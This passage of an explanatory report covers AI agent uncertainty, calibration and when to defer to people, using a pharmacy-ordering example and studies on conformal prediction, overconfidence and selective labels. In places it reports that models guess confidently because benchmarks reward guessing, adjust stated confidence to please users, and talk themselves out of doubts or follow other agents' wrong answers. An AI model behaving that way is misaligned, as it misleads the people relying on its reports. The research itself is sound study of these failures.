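| 99% for 800 orders, 54% for 200 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.90 | £26 |
| 99.9% for 800 orders, 98% for 200 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.90 | £200 |

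The agent that always reports 90% asks about everything. The agent that reports 99% or 54% acts on routine orders, at an expected loss of £20 each, and asks about the rest, so it costs about half as much. The last agent separates the same two groups but acts on both without asking. Someone who checked past results could easily correct this by treating its 98% as 54%, but no such correction would help an agent that reports the same figure every time.

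The threshold should also change from order to order. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of declining as c(x), a function of the case x, and the loss can also vary with x. If asking costs £50, the system needs only 50% confidence to place an order whose failure would cost £100, but 99.9% if failure would cost £50,000. Many systems use a simpler rule. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent reconsider its action when its stated confidence falls below a fixed threshold, typically 80% or higher, which developers choose by testing. This requires no estimate of costs, but it applies the same threshold whether a failed order would cause a shortage of gloves or of morphine.

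A pharmacist's answer can also lead to a wrong order. If this happens with probability e, the expected loss from asking is c + eL, and the agent should act alone when p > 1 − e − c/L. With e = 2%, the threshold falls from 97.5% to 95.5%. Researchers call this extension learning to defer. The system hands over a case when a person is expected to handle it enough better to justify asking, and these cases may not be the ones it is least sure about.

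In a task with many steps, the agent also needs to ask for help while a mistake is still easy to correct. Confidence in the separate steps doesn't determine confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent's demand forecast and its choice of supplier are each right 90% of the time, and the order succeeds only if both are right. If the errors are independent, 81% of orders succeed. If both errors always happen together, perhaps because both steps rely on the same faulty record, 90% succeed. If they never happen together, 80% succeed. The agent is perfectly calibrated on each step in all three cases. Lin and colleagues prove the general point with a similar example and recommend checking confidence in the final result at several points during a task.

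### Ignorance and chance

Low confidence can come from two sources. Epistemic uncertainty is due to missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might assign 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

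Suppose the ordering agent's 10% failure rate has two causes. Supplier delays announced in a notice that the agent hasn't read account for 8 percentage points, and unusually high demand for the drug accounts for the other 2. The agent can remove the first risk by reading the notice. No document available today shows who will fall ill next week, so gathering more information about the second risk would be a waste. Holding extra stock can protect the pharmacy against unusually high demand, but it doesn't make that demand easier to predict.

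A common formula splits total uncertainty into these two parts. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss. The agent considers several possible models of the world, and:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy within each model + disagreement between the models

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a supplier's factory has closed and nothing will arrive, or that it is open and the delivery is certain to arrive. Each model predicts the outcome with certainty, so all of the uncertainty, which is one bit, is epistemic. If the agent instead knows that half of this supplier's deliveries fail at random, the entire bit is aleatoric. The agent would state 50% confidence in both cases, but phoning the supplier would help only in the first, so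 it can't tell from that figure alone whether to look for information or hold more stock.

The formula is hard to apply to a language model. A deployed model has one set of weights, so there are no other models' predictions to compare with its own, and a literal calculation would count all uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge as chance.

Researchers also disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that a case like the closed factory has the greatest possible epistemic uncertainty if it is measured by how much the plausible models disagree, but almost none if it is measured by how many remain. They add that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on whether the system can hold a conversation. A program that can only answer cannot reduce the uncertainty in an ambiguous request, but one that can ask what the user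 meant can.

More data doesn't always remove ignorance either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes ignorance that more data of the same kind would remove from ignorance that only a different source can remove. The agent could collect another ten years of stock counts and still not learn of today's notice, which it would find by checking the inbox.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the two traditional terms with measures based on the decision being made and the loss from getting it wrong. This seems better for a system that has to act. If the pharmacy can work out whether some practical step would improve the order, it doesn't need to classify its uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic.

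### What information is worth

Decision theory has a standard way to work this out. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents that must choose between asking a question and acting:

net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking

Suppose the pharmacist already knows about the supplier's notice but can't predict patient numbers any better than the agent can. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is £200. If it asks the pharmacist, it pays £50 and still faces the 2% risk from patient numbers, an expected loss of £40, for a total of £90. Reading the notice costs £5 and lets the agent correct the order at no extra cost, leaving only the £40 expected loss. The total is then £45, half the expected cost of asking. It is now accurate to say that the agent is right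 98% of the time, and it should act alone because the pharmacist couldn't reduce the remaining 2% risk.

Information has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states as a general limit that an answer can't be worth seeking if it doesn't change any of the system's beliefs, its authority or the value of its later actions.

A fact can greatly change the result without changing the best decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet manufacturer whose records contain an outdated price for glucose syrup. The true price cuts the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so an agent that only has to choose the recipe gains nothing by asking about the price.

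Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks, such as delivery routes and staff rotas, in which a human or simulated operator held facts missing from the agent's records. Software calculated which facts changed the best plan. The researchers paired these with facts that sounded just as important but made no difference. For example, one vehicle's early return time might force a new route, while another's would not. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, so their questions only slightly favoured the facts that mattered. Their first plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5–28% when the models received every fact at the start. Most of the difficulty in these tasks therefore came from having to find the missing facts.

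People were also less forthcoming than the formula assumes. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of human operators' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. The total effort of asking a question may therefore include several follow-ups.

Dong and colleagues tested their formula on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 settings. One test mixed an animal-guessing game, worth one point, with medical diagnosis, worth ten. The formula scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold, which can't adjust for the higher stakes in diagnosis. But the formula takes its probabilities from the model, so a model that is wrongly certain of its first guess will calculate that no question is worth asking. The method is therefore least likely to prompt a question in the cases that most need one.

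### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. This works with any model and takes little extra computation. However, Lin and colleagues report that the estimate depends on how the request is worded and tends to be a high, round number. Because the estimate is itself generated text, it may match the success rate over many orders without reflecting the computation that produced a given order. The model may also adjust it to suit what the user seems to want.

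Before a model produces each token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and software can read these probabilities if the provider makes them available. The probability of a whole sentence is a poor guide to whether the sentence is true, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", share the probability between them, and long answers receive low probabilities merely because they contain more tokens. One remedy is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

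Software can also run the model several times and measure how often the results agree. It can group answers by meaning before counting them, so that different wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement. Ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one, and agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since runs that all read the same outdated stock count may agree on the same wrong order. Actions are also harder to group than sentences, because differently written database queries may return the same records, and identical orders may have different results if the supplier sells out between them.

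A probe is a small classifier that developers train to predict whether a model's answer is right, using the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). A trained probe needs so little compute that it can run at every step, and it may detect signs of error that don't appear in the text. But developers need access to the model's internals, which many providers don't give, and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can also predict which actions will succeed in a long task.

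All four methods can use only what the model learned in training or received in its input, so none of them can reveal the contents of an unread notice. At best, a model that has learned that suppliers often announce delays will lower its confidence until it has checked for a notice.

### A guarantee and what it depends on

Confidence figures from language models are often too high. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns them into a guarantee without assuming that they are accurate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots that follow spoken-style instructions. For each task, a language model listed possible next actions and gave each a probability. In slightly simplified form, the procedure for a target of 85% was:

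1. Collect 400 example situations and mark the correct action in each.
2. For each example, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct action.
3. Sort the scores and take the 341st smallest, since 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up.
4. In a new situation, keep every action whose score is no higher than this.
5. If one action remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

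If the 341st score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 30%. Someone might tell it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the two possible actions probabilities of 55% and 40%, the robot keeps both and asks which bowl the person means.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 341/401, or 85%, chance of being among the 341 lowest, in which case the robot keeps the correct action. The argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. With a worse model, the robot keeps more actions and asks for help more often. In tests on kitchen tasks, two models of that period,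 PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, both reached 87% correct plans, but PaLM-2L needed help in 67% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 86%.

The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action, not its movements, and assumes that the person who helps answers correctly. With PaLM-2L, the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, partly because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The 85% is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks for help. PaLM-2L chose a wrong plan in 13% of cases and acted alone in 33%. If all the wrong plans had occurred when it acted alone, about 39% of its unaided choices would have been wrong. A hospital that needs 97.5% confidence in a particular order therefore can't get it just by setting the conformal target to 97.5%.

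The method also requires the examples and the new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A robot's actions break this condition because its first move affects the situations it meets next. Ren and colleagues solved this problem by treating each complete task as one example and scoring it by the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step. In a sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot got 76% of its plans right, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

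Changes after deployment are harder to deal with. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that storing a model's weights at lower precision, or changing how random its output is, could break the guarantee even when the tasks stayed the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes models that were calibrated alone but deployed among other agents. When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, the model often abandoned its own correct one. An ordering agent that starts to receive forecasts from a second agent might lose its guarantee in this way.

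Developers can correct for some changes. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to the examples that most resemble the new requests, and needs enough of those requests but not their correct answers. This could help a pharmacy that starts serving a children's ward and receives different kinds of orders. It wouldn't help if a supplier became slower while the requests looked the same, because the answers in the old examples would no longer be right. The agent could discover the slowdown only from a message or from the deliveries themselves.

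## Why do AI agents misjudge what they know, and what helps?

Most tests of language models score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason models still produce confident falsehoods.

### Why guessing pays

If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. It scores 60 if it says "I don't know" to the other 40, and about 68 if it guesses, but guessing also produces about 32 false answers.

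Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model a confidence threshold t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering is worthwhile only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 for an answer that is 95% likely to be right, 0 for one that is 90% likely, and −1 for one that is 80% likely. The model that guessed 40 times would lose about 288 points for its errors and finish on −220 instead of 60.

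This is the deferral rule in different units. An error scores 10 points lower than a right answer and abstaining scores 1 point lower, so the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. To reproduce the pharmacy's 97.5% threshold, a test would have to deduct 39 points for each wrong order.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit. The nine include SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The researchers doubt that another specialised test of honesty would change much while developers compete on these benchmarks, so they want to add confidence thresholds to the existing tests. An evaluator could then ask the same question at several thresholds and check that the model answers only when its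 chance of being right is high enough, without asking it to state a probability.

Models already make errors after the first stage of training, when they have only learned to predict text, so guessing on tests can't be the only cause. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at that stage to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

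Their incentive argument shows which strategy scores best on tests, but not how much of present overconfidence comes from test scores. A model could also guess and, if asked, report 20% confidence in its guess. Ordinary grading neither penalizes nor rewards that honesty. An agent's equivalent of leaving an answer blank is handing the decision to a person, and a benchmark that counts only completed orders would give it no credit for phoning the pharmacist.

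### Predicting success at a task

Besides judging its finished answer, an agent should estimate whether it can do a task before spending money on trying, and revise that estimate as it works. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested both abilities in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

In a first experiment, GPT, Claude and Llama models estimated how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately attempted the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. More capable models didn't usually make better estimates, although the more capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident.

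In the next experiment, each model received nine offers of work, one after another, and could see how its earlier attempts had turned out. If it accepted an offer, it had to write a program, and it gained $1 if the program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. It should therefore have accepted whenever its chance of success was above 50%. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model could do half of them. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn 50 cents per offer.

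Over 512 such series, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the offers by the fifth one, and its profit rose. It had some ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones from the start. That ability did not improve, but the model began to profit from it once it turned down more of the doubtful offers. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures. Their choices came close to maximising expected gain given their own estimates, so they lost money mainly because those estimates were too high.

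The last experiment used 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Agents could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each one they estimated their chance of succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with the code. Of ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, while the Claude Sonnet models became more so. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose gradually on tasks they later failed. As a result, they got better at distinguishing future successes from failures early in the task, but then became worse at it than they had been at the first step. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

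These models date from 2025 or earlier. In the first two experiments, Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. No people attempted the same tasks, so the results don't show whether human programmers would have judged their own abilities more accurately. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also reports systematic overconfidence in agents, and finds that a preference for their own work doesn't explain it.

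### How a guess becomes a fact

Confidence may creep up on failing tasks partly because an agent's record of its work leaves out its doubts. Suppose a ward asks for "50 more of the usual", and the ordering agent is 70% sure that this means packs and not single vials. It writes "ward needs 50 packs" in its notes and carries on. Ten more steps follow, each with a 99% chance of being right if the note is right. The chance that the whole order is right is:

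0.70 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the agent later reads its note as a fact, it leaves out the 0.70 and arrives at about 90%.

Keeping the 70% also allows the agent to learn from later evidence. Imagine that the ward's past use would look consistent with 50 packs nine times in ten if the note were right, and two times in ten if it were wrong. If the agent looks up the record and finds it consistent, the probability that the note is right rises to:

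(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 0.91

If the record is inconsistent, the probability falls to about 23%. But if the agent had stored the note as certain, the same formula would give 100% in both cases.

Shen (2026), in *Neither Layer Alone*, gives a more general argument for storing where a belief came from. Suppose an agent's memory contains an instruction to email a supplier once it has confirmed approval. The approval may still stand, or a manager may have since replaced it. If the memory contains only the instruction, the agent receives the same input in both cases and can't respond correctly to both. Shen therefore proposes that agents store each belief with its source, date and confidence, and mark it if something newer has replaced it. Shen leaves experiments to later work.

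Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the fixed confidence threshold described earlier, did test a system that stores its doubts. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. With each action, the model writes down a confidence between 0 and 1 and an explanation of any doubt.
2. The harness keeps both in memory next to the action, so that the model sees them at later steps.
3. If the confidence is below the threshold, the model reconsiders the action three times in parallel, with its own explanation in the prompt.
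4. For each distinct action, the harness adds up the confidence of the attempts that chose it and divides by three. It picks the action with the highest score.
5. If that score is still below the threshold and the model was working from a shortened history, the harness supplies the full history and the model reconsiders again.

For example, two of the three attempts might result in a decision to phone the ward, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and the third in a decision to order at once, with a confidence of 0.95. Phoning scores 0.50 and ordering scores 0.32, so the two moderately confident attempts outweigh the very confident one.

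Zhang and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The calibration error in the table is for the confidence an agent states at its last step.

| System | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | ALFWorld calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.306 |
| Repeated sampling, without stored doubts | 69.5% | 37.1% | 0.185 |
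| Stored doubts only | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.109 |
| Reconsideration only | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.205 |
| Stored doubts and reconsideration | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.174 |

Storing the agent's doubts improved calibration most but hardly raised the success rate, while reconsidering doubtful actions raised it much more. An agent can therefore get better at predicting its failures and still fail nearly as often. Repeated sampling alone achieved over half of the full system's gain, which suggests that much of the improvement came from trying several times.

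Reconsideration can also make things worse. It tended to raise confidence more on tasks that ended in failure than on those that succeeded, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call "delusional confirmation". A model with a wrong plan, when prompted to address its doubts, may find reasons to dismiss them. Like Dong and colleagues' formula, the method also misses mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues report that stated confidence is less informative in models with fewer than seven billion weights, and that the extra attempts cause delays. A confidence threshold of about 0.9 gave the best balance between computation and success. At 0.95, the agent used far more computation checking trivial steps, for little benefit.

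### Evidence that adds nothing

Looking something up can make an agent more confident without making its confidence more accurate. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that tools such as web search cause severe overconfidence, which they attribute to noise in the results. They contrast these with tools that verify an answer, for example by running code.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, studied an extreme case in which the evidence is almost no help in predicting the answer. Twelve models received 40 questions about whether a price would be higher ten trading days later. All the dates were after the models' training data ended, and half of the prices rose. A model could give the client a forecast with a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal counted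 any forecast as a commitment.

The models committed in 6.5% of cases when given only the question, in 14.8% when also given two genuine past prices, and in 54.0% when given a full panel of genuine technical indicators. When the panel belonged to a different asset, the rate was only 3.5%, so the models did take the relevance of the evidence into account.

A separate experiment on 24 events tested the effect of false evidence. The models committed in 24.5% of cases with a short panel of genuine data, 37.6% with a full genuine panel, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every number came from another date. The false numbers therefore had about the same effect as the true ones. Aggarwal sometimes describes the 24.5% baseline as having no panel, but its prompts included a price, a recent price change and two indicators, so the experiment measures what a longer panel adds to a shorter one.

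The averages hide large differences between models. Three Claude models together committed in 1.4% of cases with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel. Four other models never committed, and three more nearly always did, though one of the four mostly produced output that the software couldn't read. The same model could also behave differently on different sets of questions. Claude Opus 4.8 committed in 12.5% of cases with the genuine full panel in this experiment, but in 86.1% of cases on another set about cryptocurrencies, sport and weather. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 45.8% in this experiment to zero on the other set.

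The 54.0% figure also includes many cautious forecasts. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel were forecasts at least 15 points away from 50%. A well-calibrated forecaster could reasonably answer "52%" to each of these questions, and Aggarwal would count every answer as a commitment. Still, the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.281, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Bad luck may account for part of this. The models agreed with one another 90% of the time and mostly followed recent trends, so if the market happened to reverse, most of them would have been wrong together.

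There is stronger evidence that the models could recognise an unpredictable question but often didn't use that ability. When Aggarwal told them to classify the question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and then almost never made a forecast. This one-paragraph instruction reduced commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, compared with 47.6% for an equally long instruction to be thorough. In a related test, the models correctly answered 99.9% of questions that a panel did settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value.

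This seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models' choices follow their estimates. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) also reports a mismatch between models' confidence and their actions. The prompts may explain the difference. Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate with each decision and stated the payoffs for success and failure. An ordinary agent may never have to give an estimate before it acts, so its harness should probably prompt it for one.

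A pharmacy's charts of a supplier's past deliveries can't show whether the supplier's factory will flood next week. But the pharmacy can't avoid a decision by declining to predict, because ordering nothing is also a decision. Aggarwal leaves to future work the cases in which declining isn't the safe choice.

### Success in forecasting contests

AI systems do well in forecasting contests, where entrants give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. This suggests that language models are not simply bad at estimating probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, which is easily small enough to be chance, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual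 professionals still took the top four places.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different contest. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. By August, none of the 527 forecasters in the contest, including the superforecasters, had convincingly beaten that price. An AI system could therefore do well on these questions mainly by copying the price.

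Even so, the results suggest that AI systems can handle uncertainty. But forecasting differs from acting. The person who writes a forecasting question has already identified what is uncertain. For example, a typical Metaculus question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. An agent that places orders has to notice for itself that a delivery date is doubtful. A forecaster can also answer "50%", while the agent must decide whether to place the order.

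Forecasters usually predict events they can't influence, whereas an agent's success depends partly on what it will do later. The agent therefore has to predict its own mistakes, as in Barkan and colleagues' experiments. It also has to revise its estimate during the task, which Metaculus doesn't require in its normal FutureEval contests. And the near-tie involved only the ten best systems. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, and an agent that a hospital buys may be closer to the average than to the best.

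A harness could still use a model's forecasting skill by asking it for a probability and letting ordinary code make the decision by comparing that number with a threshold. One of Aggarwal's experiments supports this idea. Six models reported how much of a predictive advantage they thought they had on each question. A cutoff on those reports separated answerable questions from unpredictable ones with 83.7% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for the models' own choices. The comparison somewhat favours the cutoff, because it was the best one for those particular questions.

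### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also change what training rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence q, and subtracted its Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as:

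p² − (p − q)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. Its expected reward is then p², which is highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore doesn't have to give up accuracy to report its confidence honestly.

The logarithmic score does not have this property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. The model would score higher with the wrong answer whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

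Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs containing those facts so that the model would often lack information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, on subjects such as general knowledge, science and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
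|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers on HotpotQA and elsewhere, as it would if the model always stated 100% confidence. This result is more direct evidence than Kalai and colleagues' argument that a model rewarded only for right answers has no reason to report doubt.

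The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this reduced the error less than the reward did. With the reward but without the analysis, the error was still only 0.09. When Damani and colleagues asked the conventionally trained model to write the same kind of analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

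An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. The reward also doesn't teach a model when to abstain. Because p² is never negative, answering always scores at least as well as abstaining, so something else has to determine whether the model's confidence is high enough to act on.

Aggarwal trained a small model directly on that decision, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model could work out some of them but not others. After training, it made no forecasts on the original 40 price questions but still answered the questions that the data settled. With only 40 cases, its true rate of forecasting on such price questions could be as high as about 9%.

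The effect of this training depended on the prompt's format. When the required format left no room for reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 89% to between 46% and 78%, depending on the training run. One run of a variant trained on slightly less data gave a forecast with a probability for all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrencies and weather. A developer who changed only the output format could therefore lose the benefit of the training without noticing.

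Xuan and colleagues modify the calibration reward for agents that use tools. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the agent gives them with 0% confidence. Xuan and colleagues suspect that this overlap makes learning depend too much on the mix of training examples. In their version, a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, with a further penalty for false confidence.

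Both rewards depend only on the final answer and the confidence attached to it. If an order fails because the agent misread the ward's message at the second step, the reward shows that 95% confidence at the end was too high, but not at which step the agent should have become doubtful. Training also requires knowing whether the answer was right. HotpotQA comes with an answer key, but a pharmacy may have to wait weeks to find out whether it ordered the right amount.

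## Why are deployed outcomes hard to learn from?

A real outcome is evidence only about the action the system took. When an ordering agent buys from one supplier, the outcome shows whether that delivery arrived on time, but not whether another supplier would have done better. Even that evidence is sometimes missing or misleading. By contrast, an answer key like HotpotQA's lets developers grade any answer a model might give.

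### Results that nobody sees

A lender can only learn whether an applicant would repay by granting the loan. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty after the "labels", or recorded outcomes, that machine-learning systems train on. Their example is bail, where a court can only learn whether a defendant would return for trial if the judge releases them.

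The missing cases also differ from the recorded ones, because the lender had reasons for refusing them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates how often people with certain details default if a loan officer has approved them, while the lender wants to know how likely anyone with those details is to default. Suppose officers approve people with irregular incomes only when an interview goes well, and nearly all of those borrowers repay. A model trained on data that includes the incomes but not the interviews will underestimate the risk of lending to other people with irregular incomes.

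Selective labels also make it hard to test a new model. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls running into this problem as a student while consulting for a microlender. When the model was stricter than the loan officers, he could check its refusals against repayment records, but when it was more lenient, there were no records because the officers had refused the loans.

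For example, suppose officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them default. A new model would approve 700 of the same applicants: 550 whom the officers approved, of whom 40 defaulted, and 150 whom the officers refused. If all 150 would have repaid, 5.7% of the model's loans would default; if none would have, 27.1% would. The officers' default rate of 10% lies between these figures, so the records can't show whether the model's loans would default more or less often than the officers' loans. More records with the same proportions wouldn't narrow this range.

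Lakkaraju and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a method they call contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose a lenient officer approves 80 of 100 applicants and a strict one approves 60 of 100 similar applicants. The evaluator takes the lenient officer's 80, whose outcomes are known, and has the model refuse the 20 it rates riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 60 defaulted than of the strict officer's 60, the model did better at the same approval rate. The comparison still provides no information about applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

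A randomised trial can show how the errors of two decision systems differ, even though nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who compare people deciding alone with people who receive advice from an AI system. Suppose each group of loan officers handles 1,000 randomly assigned applicants. The officers working alone approve 540 people who repay and 60 who default, while those with AI advice approve 590 who repay and 60 who default. Random assignment makes the total number of good borrowers about the same in both groups, so the officers with AI advice must have wrongly refused about 50 fewer. This comparison works for the two systems that made real decisions, but a model that has never made any can still be judged only within a range.

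### When the records confirm the mistake

A pharmacy has a similar problem with demand. Its recorded sales equal demand or stock, whichever is smaller, so they don't show how many more packs the wards wanted after stock ran out. Statisticians call such data censored.

Suppose weekly demand for a drug is 80 or 120 packs with equal chance, and the pharmacy starts each week with 100. It records sales of 80 in quiet weeks and 100 in busy ones, an average of 90. If the system then sets the starting stock to its average recorded sales, it lowers the stock to 90. It repeats the calculation after enough weeks at each new level.

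| Weekly stock | Sales in a quiet week | Sales in a busy week | Average recorded sales | Average unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 90 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 15 |
| 85 | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| 82.5 | 80 | 82.5 | 81.25 | 18.75 |

Each revision halves the gap between the stock and 80 packs, although average demand stays at 100. The system's forecasts also seem to improve, overestimating average sales by 10 packs at first, then by 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Sales also vary less from week to week, so a system that estimates its own uncertainty will become more confident. At a stock of 80, the pharmacy sells exactly 80 packs every week, as forecast, and turns away requests for 40 packs in every busy week.

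*What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) calls this method the sales-as-demand heuristic and notes that it resembles common practice in retail forecasting. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) describes a related mistake that airlines can make when they use past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers. Some passengers who would pay full fare buy cheap tickets when they can, which lowers recorded full-fare sales. The airline then reserves fewer full-fare seats and offers more cheap ones, so full-fare sales fall again.

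### Modelling the gap and ordering more

The pharmacy can start by recording whether the drug ran out. Sales of 100 from a stock of 100 then count as "at least 100" instead of exactly 100. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, combines such records:

P(demand > z) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all fully recorded demands up to z

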